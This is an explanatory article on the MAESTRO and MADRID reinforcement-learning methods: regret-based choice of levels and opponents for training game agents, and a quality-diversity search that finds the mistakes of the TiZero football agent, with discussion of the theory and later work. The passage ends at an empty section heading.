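# MAESTRO and MADRID: training and testing game-playing agents for robustness

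## What problem do MAESTRO and MADRID address, and what do they build on?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Such agents have reached expert or superhuman strength in games like Go and StarCraft, yet they often fail when the setting differs only slightly from the one they trained in. Researchers call this overfitting. In games with several players, an agent can overfit to the maps and starting positions it trained on, and also to its training opponents, so that an unfamiliar style of play defeats it. MAESTRO and MADRID address both kinds of overfitting, MAESTRO by training agents and MADRID by searching for mistakes in an agent that has already been trained.

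The two sources also interact. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) point out in *MAESTRO* that an arena without walls may be hardest against an opponent who attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be hardest against a defensive one. Practising on varied maps against one opponent, or against varied opponents on one map, would miss some of these combinations.

Mikayel Samvelyan led the work on MAESTRO with co-authors at Meta AI, University College London (UCL), Berkeley and Oxford. The team presented it at a workshop in 2022 and at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. MADRID, from UCL and Meta AI, first appeared at a workshop in 2023. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) gave the full account in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. Meta funded both projects. Each later became a chapter of Samvelyan's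 (2024) UCL doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, which went online in December 2025.

### Levels, policies and regret

Both methods treat a game as a template with some settings left open, such as where the walls stand or where the players start. Fixing those settings gives a level. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, the student is the agent in training, and a co-player is any other agent in the same game. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the best achievable score there minus the score that $\pi$ gets:

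$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = V_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - V_\theta(\pi)$$

Here $V_\theta$ is the expected total reward on the level, with later rewards usually counting for less, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that level. If there is an opponent, both terms use the same one.

An invented example with three mazes shows how regret differs from a low score.

| Maze | Best achievable score | Policy 1: score (regret) | Policy 2: score (regret) |
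|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1.0 | 0.9 (0.1) | 0.7 (0.3) |
| Winding | 0.6 | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| Goal walled off | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

If a trainer picks the maze with the lowest score, policy 1 trains on the third maze, which is unsolvable, so no policy can learn anything from it. An unsolvable level has zero regret, so picking the maze with the highest regret trains policy 1 on the winding maze instead.

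A minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. In the table, policy 2 is better by this standard because its largest regret is 0.3, compared with 0.4 for policy 1, although policy 1 has the higher average score. Choosing a policy this way protects against the worst case but may lead to lower scores on other levels.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced regret to this field in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They proved that if the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart, and some policy succeeds on every solvable level, then a minimax regret policy will also succeed on every solvable level.

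*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes a later argument about which goal an agent learns. Its example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that runs to the corner scores almost perfectly on average, so ordinary training may leave it with the wrong goal. An adversary that maximises regret would put the cheese elsewhere. The paper proves that any policy close enough to the minimax-regret optimum scores close to the best achievable on every mixture of levels. Near-optimal average performance does not guarantee this when the levels that expose the wrong goal are rare. The proof assumes that training can reach those levels and that the reward is correct there. In the paper's grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted the wrong goal better than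 training on random levels did, but not in every case.

### Choosing the levels

Dennis and colleagues gave the name unsupervised environment design (UED) to the wider task of choosing training levels automatically in response to how the student performs. Its simplest form, domain randomisation, draws levels at random. Random walls rarely form anything like a maze, and the difficulty does not follow the student's progress. The opposite approach trains an adversary to build levels on which the student scores as low as possible, but the adversary soon learns to wall off the goal.

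Their own method, PAIRED, adds a second agent on the adversary's side. Both agents play each level the adversary builds, and the adversary's reward is the second agent's score minus the student's. An impossible maze therefore earns the adversary nothing. If faster solutions also earn more reward, the adversary does best by building the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the student cannot, so the mazes get harder as the student improves. In tests on mazes that people had designed, PAIRED students solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Students trained with the score-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and students trained on random levels solved neither.

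PAIRED also guarantees that the student has a minimax-regret policy under two conditions. Training must reach a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies in which no player gains by changing its own policy alone, and the adversary and second agent must together respond as well as possible to the student. Training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, as the authors acknowledge, and the guarantees of later methods also depend on reaching one.

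In practice the adversary learns slowly, and it can exploit accidental differences between the two agents. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that, on a car-racing game, PAIRED often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent. The paper's alternative builds on Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which generates levels at random rather than learning to build them. PLR scores each level by how much the student could still learn from it, stores the highest-scoring levels in a buffer, and returns to them for further practice.

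Jiang and colleagues changed PLR in two ways. They replaced its original score, the average size of the student's prediction errors, with estimates of regret. They also stopped training the student on newly generated levels, which they used only to fill the buffer. This leaves less data to train on but gives a better theoretical guarantee. At equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret exceeds the optimum by at most twice the range of possible scores multiplied by the share of training done on random levels, so the excess disappears when that share is zero. MAESTRO uses this version of PLR.

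### Choosing the opponents

A separate line of work varied the opponents but not the levels. In self-play, the agent faces a copy of itself, so the opponent is always equally strong. However, the agent can forget how to beat earlier strategies. As in rock-paper-scissors, it may learn to beat its current self, then to beat that new version, and end up losing to a strategy it had learned to beat long before. Fictitious self-play fixes this by keeping all earlier versions and drawing opponents from them with equal probability, but many games are then against opponents too weak for the agent to learn from.

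Prioritized fictitious self-play selects each earlier version of the agent as an opponent with probability proportional to some function $f(x)$, where $x$ is the probability that the agent beats that version. Suppose the agent beats three earlier versions 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With $f(x) = 1 - x$, the toughest opponent is selected for 60% of the games and the weakest for about 7%. With $f(x) = x(1-x)$, the evenly matched opponent is selected for 58%.

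None of these rules takes the level into account. An agent that usually beats an opponent may still tend to lose to it on one particular map, and an overall win rate doesn't show this.

### Estimating regret without knowing the best policy

Calculating regret requires the best policy for each level, which is unknown outside very simple games. PAIRED uses the second agent in place of the best policy and estimates regret as the highest score from that agent's attempts minus the student's average score. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the second agent plays.

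PLR-style methods avoid the extra agent and use the student's own records. Both common scores depend on the value function $V(s_t)$, the student's learned prediction of the reward still to come from the situation $s_t$ at step $t$. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest score that the student has ever reached on the level, $R_{\max}$, and subtracts the predictions, averaged over the $T$ steps of an episode:

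$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\right)$$

If the student once scored 1.0 on a level but its predictions now average 0.3, the estimate is 0.7.

Positive value loss (PVL) looks for moments when events turned out better than the student had predicted. The error at one step is $\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$: the reward received, plus the discounted prediction for the next situation, minus the earlier prediction. From each step $t$, PVL adds up the errors until the episode ends, with less weight on distant ones:

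$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

It then replaces negative totals with zero and averages over the steps:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max(A_t, 0)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ and the constant $\lambda$ both lie between 0 and 1. Jiang and colleagues warned that PVL is highly biased because its targets depend on the student's current policy, which may be poor. MAESTRO uses MaxMC in a laser-tag game and PVL in a car-racing game.

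MADRID examines a trained agent, the target, instead of training a student. It estimates the target's regret by having a collection of other agents, called reference policies, play the same level. If one of them scores higher than the target, the target's true regret is at least that difference, because the best policy would do no worse than the reference. The estimate can therefore be too low but not too high, apart from chance variation between matches. The reference policies don't need to be strong overall, as long as one of them scores higher than the target on some level.

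### Do the replay scores measure regret?

The most direct test came from Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*. They trained an agent with PLR and MaxMC to steer a simulated robot, collected 2,500 levels spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved, and compared each level's scores with the agent's success rate. MaxMC rose slightly with success, whereas a measure of regret should fall. It did not correlate with learnability, defined as $p(1-p)$ for a success rate $p$, which is highest on levels that the agent solves half the time. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that it also ranked many mastered levels highly. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is poor value predictions, since the robot sees little of its surroundings.

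The same experiments offer some support for regret itself, so the problem seems to be in the estimates of it. Rutherford and colleagues trained an agent only on solvable levels and scored those levels by failure rate, which is close to true regret in this game. The agent matched their best method, which chooses levels by learnability and beat PLR in every domain where they compared the two.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, explain why the scores can be too low on hard levels. MaxMC can be high only if the student has already done well on the level at least once. PVL is high when the student does better than it expected, but on a hard level it mostly does worse. Their replacement score compares the student's best prospects during a stretch of play with what it went on to get. In mazes where the student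 must fetch a key to open a door, PLR did extremely poorly with MaxMC or PVL and far better with the new score.

Learnability also did poorly in the key mazes, so it is not a general solution. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that it gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, even a feasible one. Mead and colleagues' score has the same problem, because they set it to zero for unsolved levels to exclude impossible ones. Some newer work has adopted learnability anyway, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

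*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) abandons regret estimates and instead measures how far one trial update on a level shifts the policy's parameters. In unfamiliar grid mazes, its agents reached an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of results) of 96.4%, against 80.8% for the strongest competing method. Researchers have not settled on a replacement for regret estimates, and Samvelyan concedes in the thesis that misestimated regret remains a fundamental challenge.

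Maximising regret has another problem, which would remain even if regret were estimated perfectly. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) consider a T-shaped maze whose goal is on the left or right, with no visible clue. The agent earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one, so guessing averages 0 and leaves a regret of 1 that practice cannot reduce. Ordinary mazes in the same game have a regret of at most 0.9. A regret-maximising trainer therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, and the agent hardly practises the mazes it could learn.

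Beukman and colleagues showed the effect in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. Some levels revealed the correct lever, while others hid it and multiplied the rewards by ten. PLR trained its agent almost entirely on levels that hid the lever, and the agent then failed even when it could see the answer. They also tested a refined method that moves on to other levels once the largest regret can fall no further, and its agent solved every level with a visible answer. They built these games to expose the problem, and they note that it had done little harm in earlier benchmarks. It could matter more in a game like MAESTRO's laser tag, where the student sees only part of the arena and cannot tell in advance which opponent it faces.

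### Quality-diversity search

Regret ranks situations by how badly an agent plays in them, but a search for the single highest regret might return the same blunder many times. MADRID also builds on quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions that differ in chosen features. The search needs a fitness function, which measures how good a solution is, and a feature descriptor, which records the solution's values for those features. For mazes, fitness might be an agent's regret, and the features might be the number of walls and the distance to the goal.

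MAP-Elites, a simple algorithm of this kind, divides the features into a grid called the archive. Each cell holds at most one solution, and the algorithm starts by filling some cells with random ones. It then repeats a short loop:

1. Select a stored solution at random.
2. Mutate it, for instance by adding small random changes to its numbers.
3. Score the new version with the fitness function.
4. Use its features to find the cell where it belongs.
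5. Store it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the present occupant; otherwise discard it.

A maze with few walls is compared only with other mazes with few walls, so a very hard maze full of walls cannot replace it. A mutated solution may also land in a different cell from its parent, so a solution found in one part of the grid can lead to new ones in another. In MADRID, the solutions are football situations, and their fitness is the estimated regret of the team being tested.

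## How does MAESTRO choose levels and opponents together, and does it work?

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment Design Strategist for Open-Ended Learning) looks for level-opponent pairs on which the student's estimated regret is high. Samvelyan and colleagues motivate this with a made-up game that has four levels and three opponents, using a table that shows the student's regret for each pair.

| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
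|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |

A trainer that picks the level and the opponent separately, each by highest average regret, chooses level 3 and opponent C, where the student's regret is 0.4. The student's highest regret is 0.6, on level 1 against opponent A. The trainer misses this pair because the student does well on level 1 against the other two opponents and against opponent A on most other levels, which lowers both averages.

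### The algorithm

MAESTRO's opponents are earlier versions of the student. At intervals, it adds a frozen copy of the student to a population of opponents. Each copy has its own buffer of levels on which the student showed high regret against that copy. The buffer starts empty and, in the experiments, held up to 1,000 levels. MAESTRO trains only the student, so it needs less computation than methods that train a whole population at once.

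Between additions to the population, MAESTRO repeats these steps:

1. Choose an opponent, favouring the one whose buffer contains the highest estimated regret.
2. Decide at random whether to replay a stored level or try a new one. In both test games the probability of a replay was 0.5.
3. For a replay, draw a level from that opponent's buffer, play it, and update the student.
4. For a new level, generate one at random and play it against the same opponent without updating the student. Estimate the regret, and keep the level in that opponent's buffer if the estimate is among the highest there.

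In symbols, with $\mathfrak{B}$ for the population and $\Lambda(\pi')$ for the buffer of opponent $\pi'$, the favoured opponent is

$$\underset{\pi' \in \mathfrak{B}}{\arg\max}\; \max_{\theta \in \Lambda(\pi')} \widetilde{\text{Regret}}(\theta, \pi')$$

where the tilde marks an estimate. Every other opponent keeps a minimum probability of $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the size of the population, and the favoured one gets the rest, $\frac{N-\lambda(N-1)}{N}$. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.1$. With five opponents, the favoured one therefore plays 92% of the games and each of the others 2%. This minimum gives the student some practice against old opponents, and it gives a newly added copy some games in which to fill its buffer. Because the rule looks only at the highest estimate in each buffer, a single overestimated level can draw most of the games to one opponent.

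The separate buffers solve a problem with combining PLR and self-play. In self-play, the opponent changes whenever the student does, so an old regret score describes a match against an earlier opponent, and the level may now be easy or hard for different reasons. A frozen copy's policy never changes, so a score in its buffer continues to refer to the same level and opponent. The score can still go out of date as the student improves, so the rule for drawing levels from a buffer, which MAESTRO takes from PLR, gives extra weight to levels the student has not played recently.

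If the game has only one level, MAESTRO becomes a form of prioritized fictitious self-play that ranks opponents by the student's regret instead of its chance of winning.

### What the theorem guarantees

The paper's guarantee is for a modified game in which the opponent knows the level's settings in advance and the student does not. Samvelyan and colleagues think of this opponent as a specialist that has played the level many times. Their Theorem 1 covers two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If training reaches equilibrium in such a game, the student's policy is part of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the modified game, on a distribution of levels that maximises the student's regret. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which players may have private information.

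Corollary 1 covers games in which both players see everything. In these games, knowing the level in advance gives no advantage, and the student plays a Nash equilibrium policy on every level that the trainer still selects.

Both results describe an equilibrium, but the paper doesn't establish when training would converge to one. The corollary also doesn't cover levels that the trainer has stopped selecting. The proof assumes that the trainer knows the true regret and can pick any opponent policy, whereas the algorithm estimates regret and picks opponents from a small population of frozen copies of the student. These copies see no more of the level than the student does.

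The proof also has a gap. It defines equilibrium as the student scoring as well as it can against the trainer's level-opponent pairs while the trainer picks the pairs with the highest regret. It then assumes the opponent in such a pair is a best response, meaning that no other policy would hold the student to a lower score on that level. This does not follow, because an opponent can also cause high regret by having a weakness that the student fails to exploit.

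A small counterexample, which is not in the paper, shows the difference. The game has one level and one round, and the student plays A or B against one of three opponents. The table lists the student's scores, and the opponent's score is the negative of the student's.

| Opponent | Student plays A | Student plays B | Equal mix of A and B: score (regret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 (0.5) |
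| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 (1) |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 (1) |

If the student plays A with probability $p$, its regret against the three opponents is $1-p$, $2(1-p)$ and $2p$. The largest of these is smallest at $p = 1/2$, so the minimax-regret policy mixes A and B equally. The trainer responds by using opponents 2 and 3 equally often. Both conditions for equilibrium now hold, since A and B each give the student an average score of 1 and no opponent produces more regret than 2 or 3. But opponents 2 and 3 are not best responses, because they let the student score an average of 1, while opponent 1 would hold it to −0.5. The student's Nash policy is to play A every time, which guarantees a score of at least 0.

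The minimax-regret claim passes this test. The student's choices do not affect the best achievable score, so maximizing its score on the trainer's pairs also minimizes its average regret on them. The student and trainer are therefore playing a zero-sum game over regret, and the student's equilibrium policy is a minimax-regret policy.

The Nash claim also depends on an assumption that Samvelyan and colleagues make elsewhere in the paper, that each opponent has evolved to do as well as possible against the student on its levels. If this holds, each side responds optimally to the other and the conclusion follows. But the opponents are frozen copies of earlier students, which were not trained to beat the current one. The assumption can also conflict with regret maximisation. In the example, the opponent that beats the student is never among those that cause the most regret, so a trainer looking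 for a Nash equilibrium would have to choose opponents by another rule.

### Tests in laser tag and car racing

The first test game, LaserTag, takes place on a grid with walls. Each player sees a 5-by-5 area in front of it and can turn, move forward, shoot or wait. A hit gives the shooter a reward of 1 and the other player a reward of -1, and ends the episode. Training levels are random grids from 5-by-5 to 15-by-15, with walls on up to half of the cells. In some levels, the walls completely separate the players.

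In MultiCarRacing, two cars drive one lap of a track, each seeing only an image of its surroundings from above. A track consists of $n$ tiles, and a car earns $1000/n$ for reaching a tile first or $500/n$ for reaching it second. The rewards are neither zero-sum nor constant-sum, because the cars together earn $1500/n$ for a tile if both reach it and $1000/n$ if only one does, so the theorem does not cover this game. The corollary covers neither game because the players in both have a limited view.

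Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six baselines, each pairing one of two ways of choosing levels (at random or with PLR) with one of three ways of choosing opponents (self-play, fictitious self-play or prioritized fictitious self-play). The baselines choose levels and opponents independently. After training on random levels, agents from different methods played each other on human-designed levels that none of them had seen.

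| | LaserTag | MultiCarRacing |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |
| Updates per run | 40,000 | 4,500 |
| Approximate training time per run, on one GPU | 7 days | 15 days |
| Test levels | 13 | 21 Formula 1 tracks |
| Test episodes per pair of methods | 6,500 | 2,625 |

The episode counts come from playing every run of one method against every run of the other, five times on each level. One appendix of the paper lists 20 tracks, but the total of 2,625 episodes fits 21.

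MAESTRO had the highest average return in both tournaments. In LaserTag, the self-play methods led early on, but MAESTRO then overtook them. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the early lead to more frequent policy updates. In racing, MAESTRO beat each of the six baselines across the Formula 1 tracks and spent less time on the grass. The PLR baselines also did better in racing than those with random levels, so choosing levels helped even without choosing opponents to match. The paper presents these results as plots, not a table of scores.

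The theorem is about the worst case, whereas the tournaments measure average strength against a fixed set of rivals, all of which learned by related methods. Training new opponents specifically to beat the finished MAESTRO agent would test the worst case more directly, but the paper reports no such test.

MAESTRO also played against specialists, agents that had trained only on the level used for the match. It beat them on average over four LaserTag levels and three Formula 1 tracks, though it had never seen those levels before. The specialists had the same number of updates, but if an update means an actual change to the policy, MAESTRO played more games, because about half of its games are only used to score new levels. Even so, the result suggests that long practice on one level is a poor way to prepare for an unfamiliar opponent there.

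### Does choosing the pair make the difference?

The most direct evidence comes from two ablations, versions of MAESTRO that change only how it picks opponents. MAESTRO-R picks them at random. MAESTRO-P picks them by how often they beat the student, as prioritized fictitious self-play does. Over 10 training runs, the full method learned faster than both and ended up more robust. This supports choosing opponents by their highest-regret levels. The ablations do not isolate the benefit of the separate buffers, because both variants kept them. Comparing MAESTRO-P with the baseline that combines PLR and prioritized fictitious self-play would come closer, but the ablation study compares MAESTRO only with these two variants.

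Samvelyan and colleagues also estimated a student's regret at the end of training on 16 random levels against every opponent in its population. In both games, as in the made-up table, the level with the highest average regret and the opponent with the highest average regret did not form the pair with the highest regret. This is weaker evidence than the ablations because the values are MaxMC and PVL estimates, which later work found unreliable in other games. Random errors in the estimates could produce the same result even if levels and opponents affected regret independently.

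In LaserTag, MAESTRO selected levels with denser walls as training went on. The grids grew at first, while the student was learning to find its way through mazes, and shrank once stronger opponents had joined the population. In a small, dense maze, the student has to navigate and also meets its opponent early and often. The PLR baselines also chose dense walls but reduced the grid size much less. In racing, MAESTRO and the PLR baselines all came to select tracks with many notches, and the winding sections of MAESTRO's tracks gradually became less pronounced. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that such tracks leave more room for the cars to compete.

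### Joint curricula in later work

MAESTRO covers only two-player competitive games and names cooperative games as a possible extension. Much of the later work studies cooperative games, usually Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and earn points by cooking and delivering soup. A good partner has to cope with unfamiliar kitchens and with the unfamiliar habits of the other player.

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, built a benchmark that tests agents on new levels and new partners at once. Of the existing level-choosing methods they tested, only PAIRED, which trains an adversary to build levels, produced agents that generalised even partly, and only with a network design called a soft mixture of experts. Kitchens are harder to generate than mazes because a random layout may leave the pot or the onions out of reach. The paper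 concludes that the field needs methods that adapt levels and partners together.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, found that varied levels can partly replace varied partners. They acknowledge MAESTRO's point that levels and partners are not independent, but trained their agents by plain self-play on a huge number of random, solvable kitchens. When paired with people, these agents scored higher than agents trained with a diverse population of partners on a single kitchen. In self-play on one level, two cooperating agents can settle on an arbitrary convention, such as always passing on the left, that a new partner may not share. Such a convention is less likely to work when the kitchen keeps changing. The *Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* objects that the kitchen generator borrowed its wall layouts from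 the five standard test kitchens, which made the test levels more familiar to the agents than they seem.

A cooperative method that chooses pairs came from Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*. It needs no stored population. For each candidate pair it generates a random kitchen and a partner that follows the student's own policy part of the time and acts at random otherwise, sometimes with a preference for certain actions. The student and the partner play several games, and the method scores the pair by how much the returns $R$ vary in relation to their average:

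$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Mean}(R)^2}$$

The student then trains on the pairs with the highest scores. Dividing by the squared average makes scores comparable across kitchens with different reward levels, but it also favours difficult pairs. If a team earns a fixed reward when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, the score is $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the success rate. The score is 1 when the team succeeds half the time and 9 when it succeeds one time in ten, whereas learnability is highest when the team succeeds half the time.

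On three kitchens from the *Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, with partners that the agents had not met, the average returns were as follows.

| Method | Levels | Partners | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint partner and level design | Chosen as a pair | Chosen as a pair | 58.9 |
| Random pairs | Random | Random | 49.9 |
| Level curriculum with mixed partners | By learnability | Half student, half random | 44.0 |
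| Cross-environment cooperation | Random | Self-play | 23.9 |

Choosing levels carefully while keeping the same method for partners did worse than choosing both at random, so level selection alone does not explain the joint method's advantage. The last row also supports the objection to Jha and colleagues' result, because self-play on varied levels did badly when the training kitchens were unlike the test kitchens.

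None of the methods in this table uses regret, which is harder to apply when the other player is a partner. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) describes the difficulty as finding partners that expose the agent's weaknesses while still trying to cooperate. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) trained teammates to maximise the student's regret in a five-round game where two players earn 1 for making the same choice. Either player can also sabotage the game, which costs the team 1 and ends play. The resulting teammate was almost certain to sabotage in more than a third of the game's 341 possible situations. A teammate like this can still cooperate perfectly with a partner that knows its signals, so the best achievable score stays high while the student's score falls sharply.

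To prevent sabotage, ROTATE measures regret from every situation reached in play, not only from the start, and rewards the teammate for how well its ideal partner could do from there. With this change, sabotage almost disappeared, and on fixed levels ROTATE had the highest average return with new teammates in five of six tasks. Wang and colleagues also rejected a priority rule like MAESTRO's. Their student trains with all stored teammates equally often, because they feared that concentrating on the worst ones would waste training on conflicts of convention that practice cannot resolve.

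In cooperative games, regret may be a poor guide for choosing levels too. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) trained agents on a pool of 6,000 Overcooked kitchens and tested them with a simulated human partner on five new ones. Agents did better when the method chose kitchens by the team's return than by estimated regret.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) also chooses pairs, but it matches levels with instructions for the agent to carry out, because random combinations are often impossible. Michael Dennis worked on both this method and MAESTRO. Methods that choose only the level are still used for games with several agents. *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, includes PLR and ACCEL, an extension of PLR that edits high-regret levels to make new ones. TABX estimates regret with the same two scores that MAESTRO used.

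## How does MADRID find the mistakes of a trained football agent, and what did it find?

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MADRID on one football-playing system, TiZero. They searched for starting positions from which TiZero plays worse than some other policy would.

### The game and the target

Google Research Football is an open-source football simulator. In its full version, two teams of 11 play for 3,000 steps, or five minutes of match time. The ten outfield players on each side act separately, each choosing one of 19 actions at every step, such as running in one of eight directions, sprinting, passing or shooting. Built-in rules control the goalkeepers. Goals are rare. The game also includes randomness, so the same shot from the same position may go in one time and miss the next.

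Most earlier researchers had used simplified drills, such as beating a goalkeeper one on one, or had started from recordings of expert play. In *TiZero*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained the first team to learn the full game from scratch, which took 45 days on 800 CPUs and two GPUs. The team started close to a weak opponent's goal and moved through ten levels of difficulty. It then played earlier versions of itself, most often those it struggled to beat. The finished team won 85% of its evaluation matches and lost 6.5%, while the simulator's hardest built-in bot won 15.6%. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) still described TiZero as state of the art, alongside a method called fictitious cross-play.

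### How the search works

A level is a starting position, given by the coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups levels by which cell the ball is in. Each cell has a slot for each of 51 reference policies, which makes 8,160 slots. Forty-eight of these policies are checkpoints, copies of TiZero saved at different points in its training, and the other three are the simulator's easy, medium and hard bots.

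After filling some slots with random positions, MADRID follows the MAP-Elites loop. It mutates a stored level by shifting the players and the ball by random amounts, and the new level competes only for the slot that matches its ball position and reference policy.

The experiments used a variant called CMA-ME (Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Elites) that learns which mutations are useful. It draws new levels from a bell-shaped distribution and adjusts it to favour changes that have improved the archive. If moving the ball and a striker together keeps raising the regret, later mutations will tend to move them together.

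The regret estimate compares two pairings on the same level $\theta$:

$$\text{estimated regret} = V_\theta(\text{reference}, \text{TiZero}) - V_\theta(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero})$$

The value $V_\theta(A, B)$ is the average score over four runs, where a run scores 1 if team $A$ scores a goal, −1 if team $B$ does and 0 if nobody does. Each run ends at the first goal or after 128 steps, about 13 seconds of match time. In the first term, the reference policy controls one team and TiZero the other. In the second, TiZero controls both teams, and every player starts in the same place as before. If the starting position favours one team, it does so in both terms.

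The highest estimate that Samvelyan and colleagues single out is 1.75, on a scale from −2 to 2. It could arise as follows. The reference policy scores against TiZero in all four runs, for an average of 1. When TiZero plays itself, the team in the reference policy's place concedes in three runs and neither team scores in the fourth, for an average of −0.75. The estimate is the difference between these averages, 1 − (−0.75) = 1.75.

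Even a weak reference policy gives a lower bound on regret. If the easy bot truly averages 0.5 from some position and TiZero averages 0, TiZero's regret there is at least 0.5, even if TiZero would easily beat the bot over a full match. However, MADRID cannot detect a mistake that every reference policy also makes. This is a real possibility because 48 of the 51 reference policies are earlier versions of TiZero and may share its weaknesses.

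Samvelyan and colleagues call MADRID a black-box method because it runs the target without examining its internals, but they depended on TiZero's developers for the checkpoints. An outside tester might have only the built-in bots, which exposed about as much regret as checkpoints from the middle of training.

### What the search found

MADRID's archive reached a higher average regret than two baselines. The first baseline, which drew levels at random and kept no archive, had an average regret slightly below zero, so TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies from random positions. The second, which kept an archive but drew every new level from scratch instead of mutating a stored one, matched MADRID early in the search and then fell behind.

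Mutation helps if positions close to a bad one also tend to be bad. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) found this pattern in simpler control tasks such as landing a spacecraft, where most failures formed solid blocks in the space of test inputs. Others were isolated points, which a search by small mutations could easily miss.

On about 90% of the levels that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. Reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining runs ended without a goal. The search kept these levels because TiZero did badly on them, so the figures are weak evidence of how often TiZero fails in ordinary matches.

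MADRID found high-regret levels across the whole pitch, but the highest regret estimates tended to come from positions with the ball near the goal that the reference policy was attacking. The 13-second limit probably contributes to this, since a mistake in midfield rarely leads to a goal that quickly. The limit also gives no credit for slower attacks, because a team that would score after 20 seconds gets the same 0 as one that would never score.

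Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the highest-ranked levels and described 11 kinds of mistake.

| Mistake | What TiZero does | What the reference policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Offside pass | Passes to a teammate who is clearly offside, giving away a free kick | Keeps the ball, runs at the goal and scores |
| Own goal | Shoots into its own goal | Counter-attacks and often scores |
| Slow-running opponent | Tries to block the attacker instead of tackling | Walks the ball past three defenders and scores |
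| Narrow-angle shot | Shoots from the side, and the goalkeeper blocks | Moves to a better position before shooting |
| Missed pass | Runs on and shoots, and the goalkeeper blocks | Passes to a better-placed teammate, who scores |
| Shot at a sprint | Shoots while sprinting and often misses | Stops sprinting before it shoots |
| Aimless running | Runs back and forth with the ball | Attacks the goal |
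| Poor defensive position | Leaves the striker room to shoot | Closes the striker down |
| Team retreat | Runs back as a team, leaving one attacker alone near the other goal | Moves the attacker into a better position and scores |
| Hesitation | Waits, and loses the ball | Shoots at once |
| Ignored chance | Runs away from a ball it could reach before the goalkeeper | Reaches the ball first and scores |

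The offside passes are surprising because TiZero's input at each step marks teammates who may be offside. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules. A narrower reading is that it had learned to ignore the markers in positions like these.

In Lin and colleagues' evaluation, TiZero made about 19 passes per match, compared with 11.5 for the hardest built-in bot, and its training rewarded passes that led to goals. The missed passes therefore seem to be errors of judgement in particular positions rather than a general tendency to pass too little.

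TiZero's mistake against the slow-running opponent looks like overfitting to its training opponents. TiZero's players sprint all the time, and it trained against its own earlier versions. If those versions also sprinted, its defenders would rarely have faced a slow attacker.

Samvelyan and colleagues say that TiZero frequently passes to offside players, but they don't count how many levels show each mistake. Their list is therefore evidence that these mistakes occur, but not of which ones are most common.

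### How much of the regret is luck?

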